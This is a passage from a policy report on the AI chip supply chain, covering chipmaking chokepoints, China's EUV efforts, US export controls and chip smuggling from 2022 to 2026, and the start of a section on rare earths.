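| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (US, German-owned) | About 75% together |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, well ahead of AMD, Google and Broadcom (all US) | Nvidia more than 85% |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Contract manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan), far ahead of Samsung (South Korea) | TSMC about 70% |
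| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly 100% together, SK Hynix more than half |
| Advanced packaging for AI chips | TSMC, with ASE (Taiwan), Amkor and Intel (US) behind it | TSMC most of it |
| Photoresist coating machines | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | About 90% |

TSMC has a 70% share of all contract chipmaking, including simple chips for cars and household appliances. Its share of the most advanced chips is larger, and only Samsung and Intel are still trying to compete with it there.

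### Why other countries have not caught up

A chip factory depends on knowledge that its engineers have never fully written down, such as which slight drift in a machine's readings will ruin a batch next week. This makes it harder to copy than a file of model weights, which a person can duplicate exactly without understanding it. ASML says that engineers with the skills it needs are scarce and that other industries do not produce them. The Chinese EUV project hired former ASML employees for this reason. According to Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, some work under false names, and a source told Reuters that the prototype would have been impossible without their knowledge.

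Chipmakers also learn by making chips in large numbers. Every wafer has flaws, and engineers find the causes by comparing thousands of wafers. In a simple standard model, the yield, or share of chips that work, is e^(−*AD*), where *A* is the chip's area in square centimetres and *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre.

| Fatal defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip | Yield of an 8 cm² AI chip |
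|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

A new chipmaker with 0.2 defects per square centimetre could run a decent business in phone chips, but it would have to throw away four out of five large AI chips. TSMC has usually made phone chips on a new process first and large processors later, once the defects have fallen. The chipmaker with the most customers gets the most practice, which helps it keep those customers.

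Money matters too, though probably less than people assume, because governments can raise it. A new plant for advanced chips costs $20 billion or more, and the World Economic Forum essay puts the price of a top EUV machine at about $380 million. The same essay says that China has spent $150 billion, partly on trying to reproduce Dutch lithography, and that the United States is spending nearly $12 billion on TSMC's plants in Arizona. Oxford Semiconductor Conference (2026) says volume production there began in late 2024. But because "you cannot move the learning curves", as the World Economic Forum essay puts it, even when all the Arizona plants are running, they will be a generation behind TSMC's best factories in Taiwan.

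Customers have good reason to avoid untested equipment even when it is cheap. Suppose a plant sells $7 billion worth of wafers a year, and a new supplier offers an EUV machine at half price, saving the plant $190 million. If every wafer passes through the machine once and the machine lowers the yield by two percentage points, the plant loses roughly $140 million a year. These losses cancel the saving in about 16 months, and the plant has also risked a much worse failure. The new supplier, meanwhile, cannot improve its machine unless factories use it.

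Concentration sometimes breaks down, particularly when a government uses it as leverage. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). Chemicals were easier to replace than lithography machines because South Korea already had a large chemical industry, and Samsung and SK Hynix had a strong reason to test the new products. Being cut off can overcome a customer's caution, since a factory with no other supplier will accept an untested one.

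### China's attempt to build its own chain

China is the strongest test of whether this concentration can last, because it has money, engineers, a huge home market and chipmakers that can no longer buy the best foreign machines. Its largest foundry, SMIC, has no EUV machines. It prints fine features with immersion DUV machines by splitting one layer's pattern over two or more exposures, a technique called multiple patterning. The method works, but each exposure adds steps and another chance of misalignment.

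SMIC has used it since about 2022 to make chips in the 7-nanometre class, a label that no longer refers to any actual dimension. By late 2025 a Huawei phone contained a denser SMIC chip, though it still fell short of the 5-nanometre chips TSMC had been selling since 2020. Output of AI chips was small. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Press reports in early 2025 put the yield of its Ascend 910C processor at about 40%, twice that of a year earlier. Both numbers are old for this industry, and output has very likely risen since.

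Even 200,000 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days if each sustained 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, half the speed of the chip in the earlier examples. Huawei could not really devote a year's production to one run, since Chinese companies also need chips for their customers and for experiments. A shortage of this kind limits how many models a country can train and how many people can use them, but it would not reliably prevent one large run that the government treated as a priority.

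Memory may hold China back as much as processors do. In late 2025 its leading memory maker, CXMT, was still working to mass-produce HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that SK Hynix began selling in 2022. Memory makers increasingly use EUV machines as well, so China's gap in lithography also affects HBM.

Chinese toolmakers have made more progress in etching and deposition than in lithography. Many Chinese factories now use local machines to etch and deposit materials. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in this equipment, though the comparison shows little because KLA mainly sells inspection equipment. China began producing its own immersion DUV lithography machines only in mid-2026, according to Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond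 prototypes*. James puts production at five a year, compared with 130 at ASML.

Chinese chipmakers have meanwhile bought foreign machines in large numbers. They bought 41% of the machines ASML sold in 2024 and 33% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. These can't have included any EUV machines, but DUV machines last a long time. About 95% of everything ASML has sold in the past 30 years is still in use.

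#### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a working EUV prototype. According to TrendForce's summary of the report (2025), the team finished the machine in early 2025, partly with components from older ASML systems. It generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. Asia Times reports that Huawei coordinates the project, which involves thousands of engineers, along with companies and state institutes across China. The mirrors are one of the biggest remaining obstacles because the team has struggled to match Zeiss's precision, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*.

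In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source and claimed that 90% of its parts were Chinese. The source produces 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's early machines needed 250 watts to process 125 wafers an hour, so at the same ratio 15 watts would process seven or eight. ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in 2025.

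The Korean specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) saw politics behind such announcements. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thought China might be trying to persuade the United States and its allies that export restrictions were pointless. Ahn also recalled that China had claimed to have a DUV machine a few years earlier, but that no news of its use in mass production had followed. This was a fair criticism of the earlier claim, though the machines that went into production in 2026 suggest that Chinese announcements can come true several years late.

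Forecasts for Chinese EUV seem to disagree wildly, but they refer to different achievements:

| Who expects it | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, as reported by Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | A commercial light source | 2029 to 2031 |
| Experts interviewed by Jo | A viable machine for chip factories | Probably not before 2036 |

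A research centre in New York State made test chips on one of ASML's prototype machines in 2008, two years after delivery, but commercial products took another 11 years. If China made its first chips with its own prototype between 2028 and 2030 and then needed as long as ASML did, it would reach volume production between 2039 and 2041. At twice ASML's speed, it would get there between about 2033 and 2036.

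China could plausibly move faster than ASML did. Its engineers know that the method works, have examined the parts and can hire people who have already solved the problems. But ASML had the open help of Zeiss, Cymer and the world's best chipmakers, while the Shenzhen team has to buy parts through middlemen and keeps its engineers isolated from one another for secrecy. The mid-2030s looks like a reasonable central guess for when China will make EUV chips in volume, with a wide margin on either side. AI could shorten the work, but ASML's history is no guide to how much.

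The leading chipmakers will be using more advanced machines by then. Intel already uses High-NA EUV for some layers of a laptop processor in volume production, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Lagging behind matters more for a country that wants to sell processors abroad, where it has to match the best ones, than for one that wants to train powerful models at home, where it can make up for weaker chips by using more of them and more electricity. China could therefore become hard to restrain well before it catches up with TSMC.

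### Taiwan

Taiwan is a dangerous chokepoint mainly because a disruption there would cut off buyers indiscriminately, whereas the danger with most chokepoints is that their owner might choose to cut somebody off. TSMC's most advanced factories and much of the world's advanced packaging are in Taiwan, which China claims and which imports nearly all its fuel. A war could wreck the factories. A blockade could stop them without damaging a building, because they need constant electricity and regular deliveries of chemicals and spare parts.

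If TSMC stopped production, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Apple would lose their main manufacturer at once. Chinese companies would lose chips too, since many still buy less advanced ones from TSMC. Existing data centres would keep working, but the world's stock of AI chips would almost stop growing.

Recovery would be slow even with unlimited money. If a war destroyed 150 EUV machines, ASML would need more than two years to replace them at its 2026 rate, even if it supplied no one else. ASML plans to raise output by 30% in 2027, but customers already want to place orders for 2030, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026). ASML also has two manufacturing sites in Taiwan.

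Losing Taiwan's chip production would shrink the world's supply of advanced AI chips but increase China's share of it. If, to use invented figures, Taiwan made 85 of every 100 advanced AI chips, other countries outside China made 10 and China made 5, losing Taiwan's output would cut world production by 85% and raise China's share from 5% to a third. The United States would still have far more chips installed, but that advantage would shrink as they wore out or became obsolete. A crisis over Taiwan could therefore slow AI everywhere while making the race closer, and according to the argument from game theory, the incentive to race is strongest when the race is close. The crisis would also make it very hard for the two countries to negotiate a shared limit.

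### Which governments could cut off supply

Some of this concentration gives power to a single government, and some only to several acting together, depending on whether the suppliers of a given product are in the same country. To deny a country that product, every government with a capable supplier has to block sales, because the buyer will go to any supplier still allowed to sell. But advanced production needs every step of the chain, so blocking any one step is enough to stop it. The smallest coalition that can do so is therefore the group of governments at the step with suppliers in the fewest countries.

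For new EUV machines, that coalition can be one government. The Netherlands can refuse a licence, and no other country has a substitute to sell. The United States can also block sales, because ASML needs American licences for some exports and American parts for its machines. Even so, Washington chose persuasion, and began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to stop EUV sales to China, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. Germany could in theory withhold Zeiss's mirrors, but goods normally move freely within the European Union, so this would be an extraordinary step against a close partner.

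Cutting off the supply of immersion DUV machines would take at least two governments, because if the Netherlands alone blocked sales, Japan's Nikon could try to take the orders. South Korea and the United States would have to act together to cut off high-bandwidth memory, while Japan could probably cut off photoresist alone. As China produces more of its own DUV machines, no coalition will be able to deny it that technology altogether.

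Suppliers also keep some control over machines they have already delivered, because the machines need servicing. In an EUV machine, for example, tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* reports that factories typically replace this mirror after well over a year, and only Zeiss makes the replacement. An advanced factory that loses its supply of spare parts and service engineers will slow down and eventually stop, whereas AI chips already sold keep working. Service and upgrades made up nearly 30% of ASML's sales in the second quarter of 2026.

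ASML also loses little by refusing a customer when it has more orders than it can fill. It had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but could not keep up with demand from AI, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). In a slump, the Dutch government would face much stronger pressure to let it sell, especially since Chinese customers provided 29% of its sales in 2025.

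Governments have so far used these chokepoints mostly against China, but the United States depends on them too. If the Netherlands refused new machines and spare parts to every chipmaker, including those that serve American AI companies, this would eventually slow both the United States and China. The United States could retaliate by withholding the light sources and other parts that ASML gets from San Diego and Connecticut, and then neither it nor the Netherlands could make an EUV machine.

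## US chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The United States has used its position in the chip supply chain mainly to hold back China. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has required companies to get a licence before selling advanced AI chips to China. At first officials applied a "presumption of denial", meaning they refused nearly every application. They can also review applications case by case, and some of the most important changes since 2022 altered only how officials review them.

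### What needs a licence

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its controlled chips but had slower links. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

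A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test for link speed and added one for performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a customer could have bought many small chips, each below the TPP limit, and wired them together. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, below the levels that would have required a licence (a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2). The low TPP made the H20 weak for training, but its memory was faster than that of the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time of the first rule. This made the H20 very good for inference, because a chip has to read a model's weights from memory to produce each new token.

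| Nvidia chip | TPP | Sale to Chinese customers |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | Unrestricted until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Unrestricted until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | Too powerful for case-by-case review |

A rule covering only American exports would miss most of these chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or machines. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some of these, so BIS can bar a Taiwanese company from shipping a chip that has never been in the United States. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the approach to more chipmaking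 machines. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls. American officials cannot inspect most of these shipments, and foreign companies comply largely because they would rather lose Chinese customers than American suppliers.

The controls on chipmaking tools are meant to stop China from making substitutes for the chips it can't buy. Since 2022 companies have needed a licence to send American equipment to any Chinese factory making advanced processors or memory, and American citizens have needed one to work there. Tool controls take longer to have an effect than chip controls because a factory can keep using the machines it already has.

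BIS also looks at who owns the buyer. Since 17 November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a licence to buy advanced chips, even for a subsidiary in another country such as Malaysia. Some exporters later doubted that this still applied, and BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). D:5 is the group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. But the Chinese company could still legally rent the chips from a Malaysian owner.

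### From the H20 to the H200

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with easier terms for close allies, and controlled the weights of some closed models. Chip companies and several allied governments objected. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and nothing comprehensive replaced it for 18 months.

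US policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump allowed sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP), in return for 25% of the revenue.

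BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into law on 15 January. Officials would review license applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. Under the rule, Nvidia may ship at most half as many units of a product to China as it ships to American customers, and sales to China may not use factory capacity that American customers need. The buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

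Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. That is few enough that the American cap probably did not limit sales.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Renting chips was legal because BIS had concluded, in a January 2009 opinion on cloud computing, that a company that lets a foreign customer use a computer remotely exports nothing, since neither the machine nor its software changes hands. BIS confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). By the time AI companies were renting tens of thousands of chips, a Chinese developer could train a model on hardware that no one could legally ship to it.

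The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed its release, according to BIS (2026), which normally writes such rules itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for being slow to act on chip smuggling.

#### Data centres with Chinese customers

The main provision of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or to one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. In American export law, "know" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a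 ban.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator must add together the TPP of linked data centres, which share work over a network as if they were one. The limit equals about 760 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800) or 330 B200s. With 760 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a developer could do 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, would have taken more than seven months at that rate.

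A Chinese company could legally rent just under the limit from several unlinked data centres. This would be useful for serving customers and running small experiments, but not for a single large training run, because the chips in such a run have to exchange data constantly. The limit will also become less restrictive over time unless BIS lowers it. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a cluster just under the limit could do in late 2028 what needs about 27,000 H200s now.

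The clause also covers changes of use. If a data centre bought its chips for Indonesian customers and later takes on a large Chinese one, its owner needs a licence, even if the owner was not party to the original sale. The rule also applies to chips built into foreign-made servers, however little American content the servers contain. Data centres that already had large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about these older arrangements legally contestable.

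Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses what an online shop or social media app shows each user, are exempt. This exemption protects a large business for companies like Alibaba and ByteDance, but somebody has to check that chips rented to recommend videos are not also used to train language models.

#### Five more countries, and the other clauses

Another clause requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly reports. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, but they still need a separate licence to serve large Chinese customers.

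The November rule also makes it harder for chip designers in controlled countries to use foreign factories. An earlier rule requires factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless someone shows otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. This affects Chinese designers that might order AI chips from TSMC under another description.

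BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. It also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export system.

The rule does not stop Chinese companies from building data centres in the United States and using them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*. The chips never leave the country, so export controls don't apply to them.

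### Smuggling, rented chips and Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that began as part of a Chinese video game business, is an example of both ways chips got past the controls. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It installed servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This arrangement was generally legal as long as Megaspeed was not a Chinese company. Its status was in doubt because Alibaba had reportedly lent it money and most of its directors were reportedly in China.

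The evidence that Megaspeed also smuggled chips is weaker. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, at the US government's request, and found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had found "substantially" all of the chips in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If the 50,000 chips reached China, and each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 58 days.

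American officials were slow to act against Megaspeed. Their investigation began in 2024, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list, while BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected it and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. BIS did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies, until November 2026.

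Even then, the listing's legal force was disputed. BIS had left out a footnote that normally makes clear that a ban covers foreign-made goods containing American technology, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing could stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips. BIS said it could, because other rules already cover all such chips.

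Megaspeed was one of many routes. A Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received AI servers worth about $2.5 billion. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand had only a few hundred. By November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Chinese financing documents, which Moonshot disputes, suggest that an online alcohol retailer's subsidiary sold banned Nvidia servers to a company that distributes drones, and that this company rents them to Moonshot inside China.

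#### How many chips got through

The largest published estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells data on the chip industry. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel and colleagues (12 November 2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The figure comes from a model that tracks where chips are made and where they go. It excludes chips such as the H20 that Nvidia designed to stay under the limits. If each chip needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 750,000 to 1.1 million chips.

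The model is private, but in December SemiAnalysis published some of the trade statistics behind it. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Most of this gap comes from differences in how they record trade. Taiwan records a shipment's first destination, while China records where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's records and an import from Taiwan in China's. Also, not every server contains AI chips. Price is better evidence of AI chips, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost on average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server.

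Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade in 2026 at $11 billion or more. The OBON case implies about 40 megawatts of chips per billion dollars, so $11 billion would buy about 440 megawatts, a little under a third of the 1.5 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis estimates. The rest would have to come from earlier years or other routes, and SemiAnalysis believes the largest other route is re-export from the United States. The public figures make smuggling on a huge scale hard to deny, but they don't confirm SemiAnalysis's estimate.

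Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Because the controls were leaky in the four years before November 2026, the short lag of Chinese models over that period is weak evidence of what the controls would do if officials enforced them.

Companies reacted to the November rule before anyone had enforced it. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks there paused loans for data centres. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

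### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

On 2 December 2026 the research firm Rhodium Group published *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, which estimates how different policies would change the balance of computing power. The paper compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

The first scenario assumes that Trump treats access to chips as something to trade, and that Chinese companies go on renting chips, but from the large American cloud companies instead of firms like Megaspeed. The second assumes that the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and stop licensing the H200. Each scenario has two versions for 2030, depending on how much China increases its own chip production.

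The last column, which is not from Rhodium, converts the compute advantage into a lag, using the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for a country with a seventh of the leader's compute. A country with 1/*r* of the leader's compute trails by 12 × ln *r* / ln 6 months.

| Policy | Chinese chip production | US advantage in 2027 | US advantage in 2030 | Implied lag in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
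| Transactional | Grows slowly | 7 times | 5 times | 11 months |
| Transactional | Grows quickly | 7 times | 3 times | 7 months |
| Strict enforcement | Grows slowly | 12 times | 17 times | 19 months |
| Strict enforcement | Grows quickly | 12 times | 5 times | 11 months |

In the second scenario, the US compute advantage in 2027 would have been sixfold without strict enforcement, so enforcement halves China's compute. That fits Grunewald's estimate for smuggled and rented chips. By 2030, enforcement adds about eight months to China's lag if Chinese chip production grows slowly, and three to four months if it grows quickly. These are probably overestimates, because the same formula gives a lag of 13 months today, when the measured lag is about four.

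The scenarios also bear on the claim that denial speeds up China's own chip production. If this is entirely true, Chinese production grows quickly under strict enforcement and slowly under a transactional policy, and on Rhodium's numbers the American advantage in 2030 is five times under either policy. Even in this worst case, denial would produce a much larger American lead before 2030. After 2030 denial would look worse, because China would own a chip industry that nobody could cut off.

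Rhodium thinks a muddle is more likely than either scenario. Fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence in the White House would keep the United States from committing to either policy, while China continues towards self-reliance. Either policy would first require closing the smuggling and rental routes, since the government can't trade or withhold access that companies already get without permission.

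### Denial or dependence

Anthropic and many officials who favour a hard line on China want strict denial of chips to China. They expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, to give a decisive advantage to whoever achieves it first, and think the United States has only a short time to use its lead in compute. They would use the extra months to make AI safer or to bargain, and argue that American companies can slow down only if Chinese ones do too.

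Jensen Huang has argued for selling American chips to China. He sees recursive self-improvement as another step in the ordinary development of AI. He argues that Chinese developers who build on American chips and software will continue to need them, whereas a ban gives Huawei a protected market. Patel and colleagues argue similarly for renting chips to Chinese companies, though they favour some restrictions. They argue that when a Chinese company trains its models in a data centre outside China, American companies earn the profit, and the US government can watch what the company does and cut off its access almost at once.

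Renting chips to China gives the US more leverage than selling them. A sold chip works for years whatever the US government decides, so stopping sales hurts only slowly, but a rented chip can be switched off in the middle of a training run. In Farrell and Newman's terms, a rented data centre can serve both for surveillance and as a chokepoint, while a sold chip is useless for surveillance and a poor chokepoint. The case for renting is therefore much stronger than the case for selling, provided that somebody monitors the rentals. Megaspeed's customers rented at least tens of thousands of chips, and American investigators spent two years trying to establish where the rest of the company's chips were.

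#### What the companies stand to gain

Nvidia earned about $17 billion, or 13% of its revenue, from China in the year to January 2025, and could expect to earn much more without controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips*, accuses Nvidia of a long campaign to influence American policy in favour of such sales. Nvidia also has reason to fear Huawei as a future competitor outside China, so its commercial interest aligns with the argument about dependence.

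Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that give away models nearly as good as its own. Delaying those models protects Anthropic's prices, and selling fewer chips to Chinese customers could leave more for American ones. OpenAI has backed bills in Congress to tighten the controls on chips and chipmaking machines. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, suggested that Jensen Huang's opponents acted partly because Huang had supported open-source AI, and presented his removal as a victory for Anthropic's allies.

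Both companies argue for the policy that would make them more money. That does not make either argument wrong, but it is a good reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

#### What the evidence supports

The Chinese government has greatly weakened the argument for dependence, since selling chips can't make a country dependent if its government recognizes the aim and can forbid the purchases. In July 2025 Lutnick said publicly that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Within weeks Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and were discouraging companies from buying it. Rhodium describes the government as trying to do without American chips to build up its own industry.

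But Chinese companies still rent Nvidia chips through intermediaries and, it seems, buy them from smugglers. They depend on these chips for now, so the November rule can hurt them. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas chips entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by *The Business Times* in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). That implies a current gap of about six months, which matches its releases of K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026.

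Moonshot's lag grows between releases, so waiting a year instead of six months to release each new model would add about three months to its average lag, even if each model came out no further behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) forecasts a lag of up to nine months, assuming that American companies also block distillation. Moonshot could partly offset the delay by improving old models between releases, as it did with K3.1 Pro. It also has a reason to make the damage sound serious if it hopes for exemptions or for help from its government.

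The claim that denial encourages self-reliance has better support, though it is hard to say by how much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Huawei is increasingly central to what remains of China's supply. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, says that Chinese companies benefited from the restrictions. But China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before October 2022, and its officials discouraged Nvidia purchases while the United States was relaxing the controls. Selling more chips would probably slow China's move towards self-reliance a little, but would not end it.

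*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Much of the dispute over chip controls is a disagreement about how fast AI will develop, which trade statistics cannot settle. Someone who expects decades of ordinary competition will see little value in a delay of a few months and serious harm in lost sales and a stronger Huawei, while someone who expects recursive self-improvement within two or three years might accept almost any loss for the same delay.

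### Whether China has given anything up

No relaxation of the chip controls between October 2022 and November 2026 brought a Chinese commitment to slow or halt AI development. In November 2024 the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement did not cover chips. When the US government allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 and H200 chips to China, it asked for a share of Nvidia's revenue. It also suspended a separate control, on companies affiliated with blacklisted ones, for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a truce over trade and rare earths (Federal Register, 2025).

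The controls can hardly have persuaded China to restrain itself, because they have never offered it anything for doing so. A Chinese developer that stopped training frontier models would still need a licence for its chips. In the game with two countries, suppose that controls reduce China's payoff by 2 points whatever it does. Restraint is then worth 4*p* − 2 and building is worth 3*p*, so building is still better by 2 − *p*, as before. Controls can change China's choice only if they hurt it more for building than for restraint. They probably do, since a country that is building needs more chips, but that difference is a by-product and nobody has made it large enough to change the choice.

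An offer would also have to convince China that the US would lift, or at least loosen, the controls once China accepted limits, and would not reimpose them a few months later for some other reason. The US government restricted the H20 chip in April 2025 and released it in July, which gives China reason for doubt. Congress may soon make such an offer harder. In late November 2026, bills to tighten China's access to chips and chipmaking machines were on course to become part of the annual defence legislation, and a president can't easily trade away a control written into a statute.

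The leverage may also be greatest just before the US government uses it. Until 17 February 2027, Chinese companies still have rented chips they could lose, and data centre owners can still apply for licences. Officials review those applications case by case and could make approval conditional on, for instance, a Chinese developer disclosing its largest training runs or letting outsiders test its models before release. A developer that had already lost its chips and moved to Huawei's would have much less reason to agree.

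## China's rare-earth controls and the trade truce

The machines that make AI chips come from the United States and its allies, but they contain materials that China refines. The most important are rare earths, a group of 17 metals made up of scandium, yttrium and the 15 lanthanides. Most are fairly common in the ground, but they are difficult to separate. They occur together, and isolating one can take hundreds of chemical stages, according to *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI.

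Magnets account for about 95% of rare-earth consumption by value, according to the International Energy Agency's summary *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. Manufacturers make the strongest magnets from neodymium, praseodymium, iron and boron. They often add a little dysprosium or terbium, which helps a magnet keep its strength in a hot motor. Both are heavy rare earths, which are much scarcer in most ores than the light ones.

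| Stage | China's share of world output | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Mining, all rare earths | 69% | 2025 |
| Mining, the four magnet metals | 60% | 2024 |
| Refining | 91%, then 85% | 2024, then 2025 |
| Magnets | 94% | 2024 |

*Rare Earths*, a US Geological Survey summary (Johnston, 2026), estimates that China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes, which gives the first figure. The other figures are from the IEA, with the latest refining figure taken from its *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026).

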